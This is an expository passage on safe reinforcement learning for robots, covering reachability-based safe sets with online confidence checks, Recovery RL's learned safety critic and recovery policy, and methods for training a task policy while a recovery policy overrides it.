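Computing a new safe set took about two seconds in the experiments and can take minutes on other systems. Until the new set is ready, the robot depends on intervals from older data, and the online check compares those intervals with the robot's current measurements.

Akametalu, Fisac and colleagues described the first version of the check, which shrinks the safe set, in *Reachability-Based Safe Learning with Gaussian Processes* (2014). They compute a reliability margin that is 1 when the measured disturbance is in the middle of its interval, 0 at the edge and negative outside. When the margin falls to a threshold (0.1 in their first experiment), the current value of V becomes the new edge of the safe set. For example, if V is 0.3 at that moment, the recovery policy acts whenever V is 0.3 or less, until a new model is ready.

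The 2017 version leaves the safe set unchanged and uses the recovery policy while confidence is low. Confidence is the probability, given all data so far, that the disturbance at the current state lies in the interval used to compute the safe set. It starts at 95%. Suppose the interval is 0 ± 0.98 m/s², with a standard deviation of 0.5 m/s², and new measurements move the predicted mean to 0.75 m/s². Confidence then drops to about 68%. With a threshold of 80%, the recovery policy would take over and move the robot towards higher values of V. The task policy regains control once confidence rises back above the threshold.

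This check's formal guarantee covers only the current state. If confidence is 90%, the recovery policy will keep V from falling there with a probability of at least 90%. Fisac and colleagues describe the local check as a heuristic for keeping the robot out of unexplored regions.

They also derive a global check with a much stronger guarantee. It estimates the probability that the intervals hold along at least one whole curve between the edge of the safe set and the robot's current value of V. The recovery policy takes over when this probability falls to a threshold, and the theorem about curves then gives a lower bound on the probability that the robot stays safe for all time. But the estimate requires a joint probability over many states, and the numerical methods of the time could handle only about 25 sample points, so the flights used the local check.

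Both guarantees assume that the Gaussian process describes the disturbance correctly and that the disturbance depends only on the state. Wind that changes over time violates the second assumption, so old measurements at the same altitude and speed no longer apply. For slow changes, Fisac and colleagues suggest adding time as an input to the Gaussian process.

The check also cannot react to a disturbance that the robot has not yet met. How much warning it gives depends on how abruptly the disturbance changes from state to state. If *d* is currently inside its interval by a distance *m*, it stays inside for at least

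m / ((L_d + L_D)·C)

seconds, where L_d and L_D limit how fast the disturbance and the interval change between states, and *C* limits how fast the state itself changes. With m = 0.4, L_d = L_D = 1 and C = 2, this is 0.1 s. A narrow jet of air has a large L_d and gives less warning.

### The flights

In the first flight, the task policy had to learn to hover alternately at 1.5 m and 0.1 m. All its weights started at zero, so the motors gave no thrust and the quadrotor fell. At the edge of the safe set, the recovery policy commanded full thrust and stopped the fall just above the floor. After about 40 seconds, the task policy could climb on its own, and after 60 seconds it roughly followed the path. The quadrotor never crashed. This flight used a fixed disturbance bound of ±1.5 m/s² and no online check, so it tests only the game-based safe set.

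The frequent overrides slowed learning at first, because the algorithm learns from the results of its own actions. Akametalu and colleagues had already tried a remedy on a simulated cart that had to swing up a pole without leaving its track. They added a penalty to the task's objective that grows without limit towards the edge of the safe set. With the penalty, the algorithm learned the swing-up sooner and was overridden less often.

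The second flight added the Gaussian process and the check. After 10 seconds of data, the program computed a new safe set that was too large because the new intervals were too narrow in places. When the quadrotor then measured disturbances near the edge of these intervals, the recovery policy intervened several times and kept it away from the ground. A third set, based on 20 seconds of data, was smaller than the second and larger than the first. After that, low confidence triggered no more overrides. The learned safe set can therefore be too large for a while without causing a crash, if the check detects the error in time.

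In the third experiment, a lighter quadrotor followed a slow up-and-down path with a fixed disturbance bound of ±2 m/s². About 45 seconds in, the researchers switched on a fan on the floor that blew sideways and slightly upwards. The control effort needed to stay level in the airflow affected the quadrotor's vertical motion, most strongly near the floor. The quadrotor struck the ground repeatedly without the check, but when the check was used, the recovery policy took over once the measurements no longer matched the bound, and the quadrotor stayed out of the airflow for the rest of the flight.

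Akametalu and colleagues had obtained a similar result with an initial disturbance bound that was far too narrow. The measured disturbance was outside the bound from the start, so the method's guarantee did not apply. The quadrotor hit the ground twice without the check and never with it. The safe set shrank until the quadrotor was confined to the state it had computed as safest, and a new model then restored a normal safe set.

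These comparisons are good evidence that the check can prevent a crash in conditions that its theory does not cover. But they consist of single flights, so they give little indication of how often it would fail. The fan's effect also grew gradually towards the floor, which gave the check time to work.

### How far the computation scales

The flights had only two state variables. The reachability grid grows exponentially with the number of variables, as the grid of Berkenkamp and colleagues does. With 50 points per axis and four bytes per value, the grid takes 10 kilobytes for two variables, 62.5 gigabytes for six and about 390,000 terabytes for ten. The program cannot skip most of these points, because the value at each state depends on the values at the states that can follow it. *Exact and Efficient Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Decoupled Systems* (Chen and Tomlin, 2015) puts the practical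 limit at about five variables.

Some systems can be split into smaller ones. If ten variables can be divided into two groups of four and one of two, the three grids together have about 12.5 million points, which is easy to handle. Bansal, Chen and colleagues report that decomposition gave exact reachable sets for a ten-variable model of a quadrotor near hover. They also describe a formula for linear systems that gives the value at a single state without a grid. Neither method helps with a robot whose variables all affect each other nonlinearly.

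A neural network can replace the grid. *DeepReach* (Bansal and Tomlin, 2020) trains a network to satisfy the differential equation for V at sampled states and demonstrates the method on problems with nine and ten variables. The computational resources needed depend on how complicated the value function is, not directly on the number of variables. *Convergence Guarantees for Neural Network-Based Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (2024) proves that, under technical assumptions, the network approaches the true value if its training error goes to zero. In practice, some error always remains, so the network may classify an unsafe state as safe.

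Reinforcement learning can also estimate V, and some methods do so from camera images. But the recursion by itself does not determine V. If no state has a margin below −5, for example, then V = −5 everywhere also satisfies it. The backward computation avoids this false solution because it starts from V = l, but a learning algorithm may start from any guess. *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (2026) credits a 2019 paper by Fisac and others with the usual solution, a discount factor γ:

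V(s) = (1 − γ)·l(s) + γ·min( l(s), maxₐ min_d V(s′) ).

For γ below 1, this has a single solution, which approaches the original value as γ approaches 1. *Winning a Won Game* (2026) applies a learned reach-avoid filter to a four-legged robot with 36 state variables, in simulation and on hardware. The robot has to jump a 25 cm gap and land safely.

In *Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control*, Feng, Sahin and colleagues (2026) trained networks on a problem with 80 variables, the most in this line of work, and the networks labeled about 2% of the truly unsafe states as safe. The true answer is known only because the problem splits into small parts, so the result does not establish the same accuracy for an 80-variable robot. They also tested a simulated quadrotor with 13 variables that had to fly through a gate. They certified, with very high statistical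 confidence, a violation rate of at most 1% over 3.65% of the state space. Most of the rest was unsafe under any control, and two competing methods produced no certifiable region. Unlike the original game's guarantee, this certificate allows some failures, and it holds only for the simulated dynamics.

For most systems of this size, researchers have no exact solution to compare with. *Reliable Conditioned Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability via Subsolution Learning on Exact Local Windows* (2026) therefore counts collisions in simulated flights of a ten-variable quadrotor that start from states its method considers safe. Between 0.004% and 0.16% of these flights ended in a collision, depending on the obstacles, compared with 0.10% to 13.2% for DeepReach networks trained separately for each scene. *ConDR* (2026) changes the training target so that the network is trained toward a value below the true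 one, and its remaining errors should more often make the safe set too small than too large.

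## Recovery RL: a learned safety critic and a learned recovery policy

All the methods above require the designer to write down the failure states and supply at least a rough model of the dynamics. Both are difficult if the robot sees only camera images, or if it has to lift one block out of a group without knocking over the others. For such tasks, *Recovery RL* (Thananjeyan, Balakrishna et al., 2020) replaced the computed safe set with a safety critic, which estimates the risk of each proposed action, and the computed recovery policy with a learned one. The robot learns both from examples of failure that an engineer collects beforehand. The method has no safety proof, but it worked on a surgical robot that received only camera images, and several later methods build on it.

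### The safety critic

The idea of using a second policy to return to safety predates Recovery RL. *Learning to be Safe* (Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues, 2020) traces it to 2008, when Hans and others combined a backup policy with a "safety function" estimated from data. A 2017 method trained a policy to return the robot to its starting states, whereas Recovery RL only returns it to a nearby low-risk state, which is usually quicker.

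The critic itself comes from Srinivasan and colleagues' own method, SQRL (safety Q-functions for reinforcement learning). For a state *s* and an action *a*, the risk is

Q(s, a) = c(s) + (1 − c(s))·γ·E[Q(s′, a′)].

Here *c* is the violation signal, s′ is the next state, a′ is the action the current policy takes there, and γ is a discount factor for risk, separate from the one for reward. The risk is 1 in a failure state, and in any other state it is γ times the expected risk at the next step. Because an episode ends at its first violation, a violation *k* steps ahead with probability *p* adds p·γᵏ to the risk. With γ = 1, Q would be the probability that the robot ever fails.

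The critic is a neural network trained to reduce the squared difference between its estimate of Q(s, a) and the right-hand side of the equation for each recorded step. The only information about failure that training requires is a label of 0 or 1 for each state. Recovery RL trains two copies of the critic and uses the higher of the two estimates to reduce the chance of underestimating the risk.

SQRL uses the critic to filter the actions of a single policy. It draws several actions from the policy, discards those whose risk exceeds a threshold and picks one of the rest. If none pass, it takes the least risky one. It also penalises risk when it trains the policy. In simulation, a four-legged robot that had practised at 0.3 m/s learned to run at 0.4 m/s and fell about 5% of the time, roughly a third as often as without the critic. The threshold controls how much risk the agent accepts. In another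 simulated task, the shortest path to the goal was a narrow bridge between two lava pits. With a threshold of 0.2 the agent crossed the bridge, and with 0.05 it walked around the pits.

All of SQRL's candidate actions come from the task policy. If that policy strongly favors a dangerous action, even the least risky candidate may be dangerous. Thananjeyan and colleagues also argue that a single policy trained both to explore for reward and to avoid risk may do the task poorly. They therefore train a task policy for reward alone and a recovery policy for low risk alone.

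### Switching between the two policies

The recovery set contains every state-action pair whose estimated risk exceeds a threshold ε. At each step, the robot applies

- the task policy's action, if Q(s, a_task) ≤ ε;
- the recovery policy's action otherwise.

The whole algorithm runs as follows:

1. An engineer collects offline data that include violations, and the algorithm trains the critic and the recovery policy on them.
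2. The task policy proposes an action in the current state.
3. The critic scores the proposal, and the switching rule determines which policy's action the robot applies.
4. The robot observes the next state, the reward and the violation signal. A violation ends the episode.
5. The algorithm stores the step twice. The record for the critic and the recovery policy contains the action that the robot applied, while the record for the task policy contains the action that it proposed.
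6. It updates all three networks and returns to step 2.

After pretraining, the critic learns from the combined behavior of the task and recovery policies, so it estimates the risk of taking the proposed action and then continuing under the same switching rule. A bold action can have a low estimated risk if the recovery policy can correct it afterwards. As the recovery policy improves, the recovery set can shrink, which gives the task policy more freedom.

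At the start of online learning, the critic overestimates the risk of most actions because it still reflects the behaviour in the offline data, much of which leads directly to failure. Luo, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021), who extend the method in *MESA*, consider this desirable because the robot begins cautiously and the estimates fall as it collects data from its own policies.

### How far ahead the critic looks

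The discount factor and the threshold together determine how early the recovery policy takes over. If a violation is certain to occur exactly *k* steps ahead, its score is γᵏ. This exceeds ε only if

k < ln ε / ln γ.

In the block-lifting task, one version of Recovery RL used γ = 0.75 and ε = 0.25. A violation certain to occur four steps ahead then scores 0.75⁴ = 0.316 and triggers recovery, while one five steps ahead scores 0.237 and is treated as safe. These scores are calculated from the paper's table of settings, and the same calculation gives look-aheads of two to eight steps across all its tasks.

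The threshold therefore does not directly limit the probability of failure. With the same settings, an action with a 30% chance of a violation at the next step and no risk after that scores 0.3 × 0.75 = 0.225, so the robot would accept it.

A short look-ahead is a problem for systems that need time to stop. The cart in the earlier example is 0.9 m from the wall at 2 m/s and, with brakes limited to 2 m/s², can no longer stop in time. With a decision every 0.1 s, it hits the wall at step 7 if it brakes fully and at step 5 if it coasts. The corresponding scores, 0.13 and 0.237, are both below the threshold, so the task policy would stay in control even with a perfectly accurate critic. A full stop from 2 m/s takes ten steps. With γ = 0.9, a violation ten steps ahead scores 0.35, which is above the same threshold, so recovery would start early enough.

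When Thananjeyan and colleagues raised the discount factor too far, high risk estimates spread over so much of the state space that safe and unsafe states became hard to tell apart. *Safe Autonomous Racing via Approximate Reachability on Ego-vision* (2021) compared critics with the true safe set of a system like the cart, whose controller sets the acceleration. A critic trained as in SQRL identified most of the safe states correctly, but how well it separated them from unsafe ones depended strongly on the threshold.

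Two of the tasks in the Recovery RL paper don't have the cart's difficulty, because the agent is a point whose action sets its velocity almost directly. It can turn away from an obstacle within a step or two.

### Two ways to recover

Thananjeyan and colleagues tested two kinds of recovery policy. The first is a neural network that maps the state to an action and is trained by gradient descent to choose actions that the critic gives low estimates. This version needs no dynamics model, but it depends heavily on the critic, because training can also lead the policy toward actions whose estimates are low only by mistake.

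The second version plans with a learned dynamics model. The model predicts the states that would follow from a sequence of actions, and the planner looks for the sequence with the lowest total risk,

Q(s₀, a₀) + Q(s₁, a₁) + … + Q(s_H, a_H),

where s₀ is the present state and the later states are predictions. The planner draws 400 candidate sequences, keeps the best 40, draws new candidates resembling these and repeats this for five rounds. The robot plans anew at every step, as in the predictive control of Koller and colleagues. The horizon *H* was between 5 and 15 steps.

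The dynamics model is an ensemble of five neural networks for tasks with few state variables and a latent model for images. The critic's estimate alone determines when to switch, regardless of how much the five networks disagree. *SEVI* (2026) later changed both the critic and the switching rule to account for uncertainty. In their supplement, Thananjeyan and colleagues mention a variant that would use the dynamics model to check whether the next few state-action pairs enter the recovery set, but they did not test it.

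### The experiments

In four of the six simulated tasks, a point has to navigate to a goal without hitting obstacles or walls. In one of these, a maze, the agent sees only images. In the remaining two tasks, called Object Extraction, a gripper has to lift a red block from among others without tilting any block by 15 degrees or more. In one of the two, the gripper must also avoid touching a second arm that swings through the workspace.

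To collect the offline data for navigation, a simple program repeatedly placed the point at random and steered it into the nearest obstacle. In the block tasks, a simple controller guided the gripper toward the red block, with random noise near the block to make toppling likely. Violations occurred in 363 of the 20,000 transitions recorded for Object Extraction (1.8%) and in 649 of the 6,000 recorded for the surgical robot. The robot therefore fails many times before it starts to learn its task, although under conditions that an engineer controls. The results count only violations from the start of online learning.

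The paper compared Recovery RL with five earlier safe methods and one that ignored constraints. One of the five subtracted a fixed penalty from the reward after each violation. The other four, including SQRL, shared Recovery RL's pretrained critic but used its estimates when training a single policy. Since every method also used the same task-learning algorithm, the comparison mostly tests how best to use a critic. The researchers chose γ and ε for Recovery RL, then used the same values for the other critic-based methods. This may have favoured Recovery RL, although they tuned the other methods' penalty weights extensively.

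#### The ratio of successes to violations

The main measure is the ratio

(successes + 1) / (violations + 1),

counted over the whole of online learning. The added ones prevent division by zero. The ratio puts safety and progress into one number, but it conceals large differences. A method with 999 successes and 99 violations scores 10, and so does one with 99 successes and 9 violations, although the first damages the robot eleven times as often. When violations are rare, a single one changes the result drastically. A method with 500 successes scores 501 without a violation and 250.5 with one. A robot that does nothing scores 1, the same as one with 200 successes and 200 violations.

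In simulation, with ten random seeds per method, Recovery RL's ratio of successes to violations was 2 to 20 times that of the next best method. The supplement also reports successes and violations separately. In Object Extraction, Recovery RL with a planner had both the most successes and the fewest violations. With the swinging arm, however, another method succeeded more often, and in some tasks another method had fewer violations but also fewer successes.

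Both kinds of recovery policy clearly beat the earlier methods in the navigation tasks, but only the planner did in the two block tasks. Thananjeyan and colleagues suggest that planning compensates better for errors in the critic. This is plausible because the planner adds up estimates along a whole trajectory, so a single underestimate has less influence. They did not test this explanation separately.

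#### The surgical robot

The physical experiments used the da Vinci Research Kit, a surgical research robot. Its delicate arms move imprecisely because cables drive them. The robot had to bring the tip of its instrument to within 2 mm of a target without touching red, 3D-printed obstacles. The policies received only 48 × 64 pixel colour images from an overhead camera. Recovery RL used the recovery policy that directly minimises the safety critic's output.

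Recovery RL's ratio was three times that of the next best method. The comparison covered only two other methods, one without constraints and one that adds a weighted risk penalty to the task policy's training objective, with three runs each. It shows that Recovery RL can work on images from a real robot, but three runs are too few to estimate how much the gain would vary. In a second experiment, the robot had to avoid an invisible zone in the middle of the workspace, and Recovery RL again had more successes and fewer violations than the same two methods. The Recovery RL project page lists larger gains than the paper, 2 to 80 times in simulation and 12 times on the physical robot, with no explanation for the difference.

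#### Removing parts of the method

Further experiments on Object Extraction removed one part of the method at a time. Performance dropped sharply without pretraining on the offline data, but much less when the critic and recovery policy were frozen after pretraining, so most of the knowledge about danger in this task came from the offline data. The method rarely completed the task when the task policy was not trained on its own proposed actions.

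Recovery RL still performed well with 1,000 offline transitions instead of 20,000, but its performance dropped markedly with fewer than 1,000. If violations were as frequent in the smaller set as in the full one, the smaller set contained about 18. This is encouraging for physical robots, although the result comes from a simulation in which the same simple controller produced all the data. Recovery RL also worked well across a range of thresholds, whereas the penalty-based methods were sensitive to the penalty's weight.

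### Late and missed warnings

The supplement records which policy was in control when each violation occurred. If it was the recovery policy, the critic had detected the danger but the robot failed anyway; if it was the task policy, the critic had missed the danger. The table gives the share of violations that occurred under the recovery policy.

| Task | Direct descent of the critic | Planning |
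|---|---|---|
| Maze | 83% | 86% |
| Maze with images | 72% | 58% |
| Object Extraction | 95% | 98% |
| Object Extraction with swinging arm | 55% | 27% |
| Surgical robot with obstacles | 0% | not tested |

In Object Extraction, almost all violations occurred after the switch to the recovery policy. The recovery policy may have chosen poor actions, or it may have taken over too late for any action to help. Thananjeyan and colleagues count both as recovery errors, so the percentages don't separate the two causes. With the planner's settings for this task (γ = 0.85 and ε = 0.35), even a violation that is certain to happen triggers recovery at most six steps ahead, which leaves little time if a block has already begun to tip.

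Testing the recovery policy on its own can separate the two causes. *SafeExplorer* (2026) recommends starting the policy in near-failure states like those in which it would take over, and counting how often it prevents the failure. In experiments with a simulated two-legged walker, this rate predicted how useful a recovery policy would be during task training, but the return from the policy's own training did not.

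On the surgical robot, by contrast, the task policy was in control at every violation, so a better recovery policy could not have prevented any of them. The threshold was low enough to catch an imminent collision. With γ = 0.55 and ε = 0.05, even a 10% chance of a collision at the next step scores 0.055 and triggers recovery. The critic's estimates must therefore have been very low just before the collisions. Thananjeyan and colleagues identify the quality of the critic as the bottleneck in this task. The imprecise cables may also have moved the instrument into obstacles that the chosen action would normally have avoided.

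Because the recovery policy was active at most violations in simulation, Thananjeyan and colleagues suggest that the critic could call a human supervisor when a recovery policy is difficult to learn. This could help in Object Extraction if the warning comes early enough for a person to react, but on the surgical robot the supervisor would have received no warning before the collisions.

### Independent tests

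Other groups have obtained weaker results with Recovery RL. *SafeRL-Kit* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) compared it with four other safe methods on two simulated driving tasks. In the first, a car earns reward for driving forward but must stay below 1.5 m/s. With Recovery RL, the car exceeded the limit in an average of 187 steps per episode, out of at most 500. The average was 7 for a method with a self-adjusting penalty on risk and 5 for the researchers' own new method. In the second, a car had to drive through dense traffic. Recovery RL reached the destination most often, in 78% of episodes, but also had the most steps with a safety violation, about 14 per episode compared with 3 to 13 for the others.

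Zhang and colleagues suspect that errors in the critic were the main cause. Their test also differed from the original method in ways that probably hurt performance. They skipped pretraining on examples of failure, which had proved essential in the original experiments. Instead, the critic learned during a warm-up phase in which it could not yet trigger recovery. They also set γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.1, so a violation that is certain to happen triggers recovery up to 229 steps ahead, compared with at most eight in the original. With such a high discount factor, the critic may have estimated high risk almost everywhere, a problem that Thananjeyan and colleagues describe.

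Episodes also continued after a violation, because the cars learned poorly when each violation ended the episode. But the critic's equation stayed the same. It assigns a risk of 1 to every step above the speed limit, whether the car is braking or accelerating, so the recovery policy can learn little from the critic about how to get back below the limit. This does not matter in the original experiments, because no action follows a violation. The driving results are therefore good evidence that Recovery RL depends on its pretraining and settings, but weaker evidence of how it performs when used as designed.

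Li, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Failure-Aware RL*, tested the critic alone. Their robot arm first learns to push objects from demonstrations and then improves by trial and error. To judge an action, they use a learned model to predict the next few steps under the task policy and add up the predicted violations, with a discount. In one experiment, they replaced this prediction with Recovery RL's critic and kept the rest of the method. The number of failed episodes during a million simulated steps rose in all four tasks:

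| Task | Prediction with a model | Recovery RL's critic | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep a pushed puck within bounds | 951 | 1,251 | 32% |
| Keep a rolling ball within bounds | 879 | 1,687 | 92% |
| Push a fragile object around a wall | 3,393 | 4,234 | 25% |
| Push an object past a vase | 1,915 | 2,175 | 14% |

The increase was largest for the rolling ball, which keeps moving after the robot hits it. In the vase task, the difference was smaller than the reported variation in the results. The experiment supports checking several predicted steps, a variant that Thananjeyan and colleagues had mentioned but not tested. But the two critics also estimate different things. The model-based critic predicts what happens if the task policy stays in control, whereas Recovery RL's critic accounts for later corrections by the recovery policy.

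Li and colleagues also replaced their recovery policy with a planner, and failures again rose in all four tasks. But in Recovery RL's Object Extraction task, planning had worked better than the learned policy. The results probably differ because Li and colleagues' policy started from 120 demonstrations of escaping near-failure states, while Recovery RL's learned only by lowering the critic's estimates.

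### Adapting the critic to changed dynamics

A critic trained on one robot may be wrong for another, or for the same robot after a motor fails. The failure states remain the same, but different actions now lead to them. The extension MESA (meta-learning for safe adaptation) uses data from several versions of the robot to train the critic to adapt to a new version with little data.

The critic's initial weights ψ should become good weights for any version after a small amount of training. For version *i*, one training step gives

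ψᵢ′ = ψ − α∇Lᵢ(ψ),

where Lᵢ is the critic's error on that version's data and α is the step size. The algorithm then changes ψ to reduce the sum of the errors Lᵢ(ψᵢ′), measured after this step. Training on all the data at once would instead look for a single critic that fits every version reasonably well, even if no critic can. After this first phase, MESA adapts the critic to a small data set from the new version and trains a recovery policy on the same data. In the last phase, the robot learns its task with Recovery RL.

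Luo and colleagues tested MESA on five simulated tasks with five random seeds each. It reduced violations by up to half compared with earlier methods while keeping similar task performance. The advantage was clearest for two simulated walking robots, the two-legged HalfCheetah and the four-legged Ant, each with a joint that had lost power. In the two navigation tasks, ordinary training on the combined data did almost as well. Luo and colleagues think this is because the change in dynamics hardly altered which behaviour was safe.

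The adapted critic also worked when a joint lost only part of its power, although the training data contained only complete failures. Reducing HalfCheetah's adaptation set from 40,000 transitions to 10,000, equivalent to ten episodes, did not cause a large loss of performance, but reducing it to 5,000 did.

The reduction in violations covers only the last phase. The full adaptation set for HalfCheetah contains about 2,400 violations, in which the head hits the ground, and the set for Ant contains about 11,200. A random policy collected this data on the new version of the robot, and episodes continued after each violation. Collecting data this way on hardware could cause the damage the method is meant to prevent. Luo and colleagues propose using accident logs from earlier robots as training data, but the adaptation data must still come from the robot in its changed condition.

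### What a guarantee would require

Thananjeyan and colleagues left formal guarantees to future work. They say Recovery RL would have properties similar to those of Fisac and colleagues' method under the same additional assumptions, namely known dynamics and a safe set that is invariant under every allowed disturbance. However, Recovery RL was designed to work without these assumptions.

Srinivasan and colleagues do prove a theorem about SQRL. It limits the discounted risk of every policy that occurs while the robot learns a new task. The theorem has four assumptions, which they make only for the analysis and not for their experiments:

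- The critic gives the exact risk of every state-action pair that the robot has experienced.
- An action either cannot lead directly to a given failure state or does so with a probability above ε.
- The pretraining data cover every state and action that occurs later.
- In every state that is not a failure, some action can lead to another state that is not a failure.

The first and third assumptions are hard to satisfy with a neural network and a robot that is learning something new. The fourth largely removes the difference between admissible and recoverable states, so it rules out systems with momentum, such as the cart.

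The supplement to the Recovery RL paper gives an informal argument that the overrides need not prevent the task policy from learning to do its task well. The overrides are part of the task policy's environment, as if a dangerous action had the effect of the recovery action. If the critic and the recovery policy stay fixed after pretraining, this environment does not change, and the usual theory of reinforcement learning applies. In the full method, both keep learning, so the environment can change even within an episode. In Object Extraction, keeping them fixed reduced performance relatively little, so the fixed version, which the argument covers, may be practical there.

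*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) later proved that a sufficiently permissive safety filter does not reduce a task policy's eventual performance. In two simulated tasks, a filter that checked simulated trajectories allowed no violations across five random seeds. A learned critic may not be permissive enough. If it overestimates the risk of an action that the best policy needs, the robot never gets to try that action, so it collects no data that would directly correct the estimate.

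## Training the task policy while another policy overrides it

During an override, the task policy proposes one action and the robot carries out another. The robot then observes a reward and a next state, which the learning algorithm can attribute to either action. The choice of action affects whether the task policy stops proposing unsafe actions, and therefore whether it would be safe without the recovery policy.

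### Which action gets the credit

Suppose a robot stands in front of a wall and can move forward or back. The safety filter overrides every proposal to move forward, and the recovery policy moves the robot back, for a return of 2. The learned estimate of the return is 2 for moving back and 5 for moving forward, because moving forward worked well in open space. The task policy therefore proposes to move forward.

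If the algorithm credits the executed action, it compares the observed return with the estimate for moving back, which is already correct. The estimate for moving forward stays at 5 because the robot never collects data about that action. The task policy therefore proposes moving forward at every visit, and it will drive the robot into the wall as soon as someone removes the filter.

If the algorithm attributes the outcome to the proposed action instead of the executed one, its estimate for moving forward falls towards 2. Recovery RL uses this remedy, called action relabelling, and rarely completed its block-lifting task without it.

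However, both estimates are now 2, so training does not favor moving back. The task policy learns to avoid an unsafe proposal only if the override reduces its reward, for example because the recovery policy retreats farther than necessary.

Policy-gradient methods, which adjust action probabilities directly, have a related problem. In the simplest case, they change the log-probability of each recorded action in proportion to the return that followed. If the robot backs away, falls and receives a return of −1, an algorithm that records the executed action makes backing away less likely. With only two actions, this makes the policy more likely to propose driving into the wall. The correct average change is zero, because both proposals have the same outcome under the filter.

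### A gradient for runs that two policies share

*SafeExplorer* derives a gradient estimator that leaves out the recovery policy's actions but keeps their consequences. The recovery policy takes over when a robot's height and tilt are too far from those of upright standing, and returns control once they are close enough again. The objective is to maximise the mixed return J_mix, the expected return of runs in which both policies act.

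The probability of a particular run τ is a product of four parts:

p(τ) = p(s₁) · ∏ π(aₜ | sₜ) · ∏ π_rec(aₜ | sₜ) · ∏ P(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ).

The first product covers the steps inside the region, where the task policy π acts. The second covers the steps outside it, where the recovery policy π_rec acts, and the third contains the dynamics at every step. Only the first product depends on the task policy's parameters θ. The gradient of p(τ) equals p(τ) times the gradient of its logarithm, and the logarithm turns the products into sums. All terms without θ then vanish, which leaves

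∇J_mix = E[ r(τ) · Σ ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ) ],

where the sum runs over the steps inside the region and r(τ) is the discounted return of the whole run. Suppose the task policy acts at steps 1 and 3, the recovery policy acts at step 2, and the return is 5. The estimate from this run is 5 times the sum of the gradients for steps 1 and 3. If the recovery had ended in a fall, the return would have been lower, and so would the credit for the action at step 1 that made the recovery necessary.

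The formula does not use the probability of a recovery action, unlike importance sampling, the usual correction for data from another policy. Importance sampling weights each step by the ratio of the two policies' probabilities, which is undefined when the recovery policy is deterministic because such a policy has no probability density.

"Unbiased" means that the estimate, averaged over all possible runs, equals the gradient of J_mix. It doesn't mean that training with this estimate maximises the return the task policy would get when acting alone. The proof also requires that the recovery policy does not depend on θ and that whether it takes over depends only on the state.

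Recovery RL does not meet the last condition, because its switch depends on the proposed action. Suppose the task policy can propose two actions. The first triggers an override and leads to a return of 3, and the second leads to a return of 2 without an override. Making the first proposal more likely would raise the mixed return. But the formula above would include only the second action, and because its return is positive, the average update would make that action more likely. Relabelling gives the correct direction in this case.

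*SafeExplorer* states that relabelling biases policy-gradient methods. This is doubtful if the override depends only on the state, because the outcome is then independent of the action the task policy proposed, and that action's term in the gradient averages to zero. In that case, relabelling makes the basic gradient estimate noisier but not biased. The bias arises when the algorithm records the executed action as if the task policy had chosen it.

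The complete algorithm is a version of proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a policy-gradient method. It is no longer exactly unbiased, because it inherits PPO's approximations and divides by the number of steps inside the region, which varies from batch to batch. The paper estimates the relative bias from this division at about 0.01% to 0.1%.

Two further components compensate for the recovery steps that the gradient leaves out. The first sets the value of the state where recovery begins. Recovery steps earn no reward during training, so if the robot returns to the region after *k* steps, this value is γᵏ times the estimated value of the state it returns to. With γ = 0.99, a recovery of 20 steps back to a state worth 100 gives a value of about 82. The second trains the task policy to imitate the recovery policy's actions, but only from successful recoveries. This deliberately adds a bias,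 to teach the task policy what to do outside the region.

### Fewer falls, and the falls of the recovery policy

The experiments used the simulated HalfCheetah and Ant robots and a model of the Unitree Go1, a commercial four-legged robot. Each robot had a recovery policy trained separately to stabilise it. The table gives the average number of falls over ten random seeds.

| Method | HalfCheetah | Ant | Go1 |
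|---|---|---|---|
| PPO without recovery | 3,899 | 37,600 | 17,458 |
| Adapted Recovery RL | 1,298 | 51,987 | 1,753 |
| Constrained policy optimisation | 17 | 838 | 37,364 |
| SafeExplorer | 15 | 866 | 830 |
| SafeExplorer, including falls while training the recovery policy | 183 | 18,589 | 6,299 |

Compared with PPO, SafeExplorer reduced falls on three robots by factors of 255, 43 and 21, with similar or higher reward. Constrained policy optimisation, which trains a single policy under a limit on expected falls, led to about as few falls on the first two robots but earned less reward (1,153 on Ant, compared with SafeExplorer's 2,698).

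The last row shows how much of the reduction in falls comes from moving them to an earlier phase. Counting those earlier falls shrinks the reductions to factors of 21, 2.0 and 2.8. The reductions grow again if several training runs share one recovery policy, and the earlier falls may matter less if they happen in simulation or in a protective rig. Even so, the 830 falls on the Go1 occurred in the equivalent of 44 hours of robot time, or about 19 per hour, which would be a lot for a physical robot.

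The adapted Recovery RL uses relabelling within PPO, with the same trigger and recovery policy as SafeExplorer. It lacks the original's safety critic and its way of learning from stored data, so its results are weak evidence about the original method. In a separate tuning test on the Go1, its number of falls varied so much between seeds that the difference from SafeExplorer was not statistically significant at two of the three trigger settings.

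Removing components one at a time only partly supports the corrected gradient. A version that credited the executed actions to the task policy fell 3.4 to 11 times as often as the full method, but earned competitive or higher reward on HalfCheetah and the Go1. With the corrected gradient alone, HalfCheetah earned less than with any other version. On Ant, where about 9% of recoveries ended in a fall, the largest gain came from imitating successful recoveries, which added 2,524 to the reward. The full method reached the target reward on all ten seeds, while no version without this selective imitation reached it on more than two. The gradient corrects how the task policy learns inside the region, but on Ant most of the improvement seems to come from what the policy learned about states outside it.

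The method also needs a reasonably good recovery policy. On Walker2D, a simulated two-legged walker, weak recovery policies led to about three times as many falls as PPO alone and prevented the robot from learning its task.

### When the two policies work against each other

Even with correct credit assignment, the task policy can keep proposing the same action that triggers the override. *Learning to Recover for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Yuan and Ren, 2023) describes a robot whose target lies behind an obstacle. The task policy drives the robot straight towards the target until it enters the recovery set. The recovery policy then drives it back out, and the task policy takes over and drives it in again. The robot can get stuck in this loop, sometimes even after both policies have finished training. Wang and colleagues call this the adversarial phenomenon.

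Their remedy adds a bonus to the task policy's reward:

b(s, a) = α · f(risk) · ⟨a, a_rec⟩.

α sets the size of the bonus, and *f* rises from about 0 at low risk to 1 at high risk. The last factor is the dot product of the proposed action and the recovery action. If the recovery action is one unit to the left, the product is −1 for a proposed action of one unit to the right, 0 for one unit straight ahead and 1 for one unit to the left. The task policy therefore learns to propose actions similar to the recovery policy's where the risk is high, while its reward far from obstacles hardly changes.

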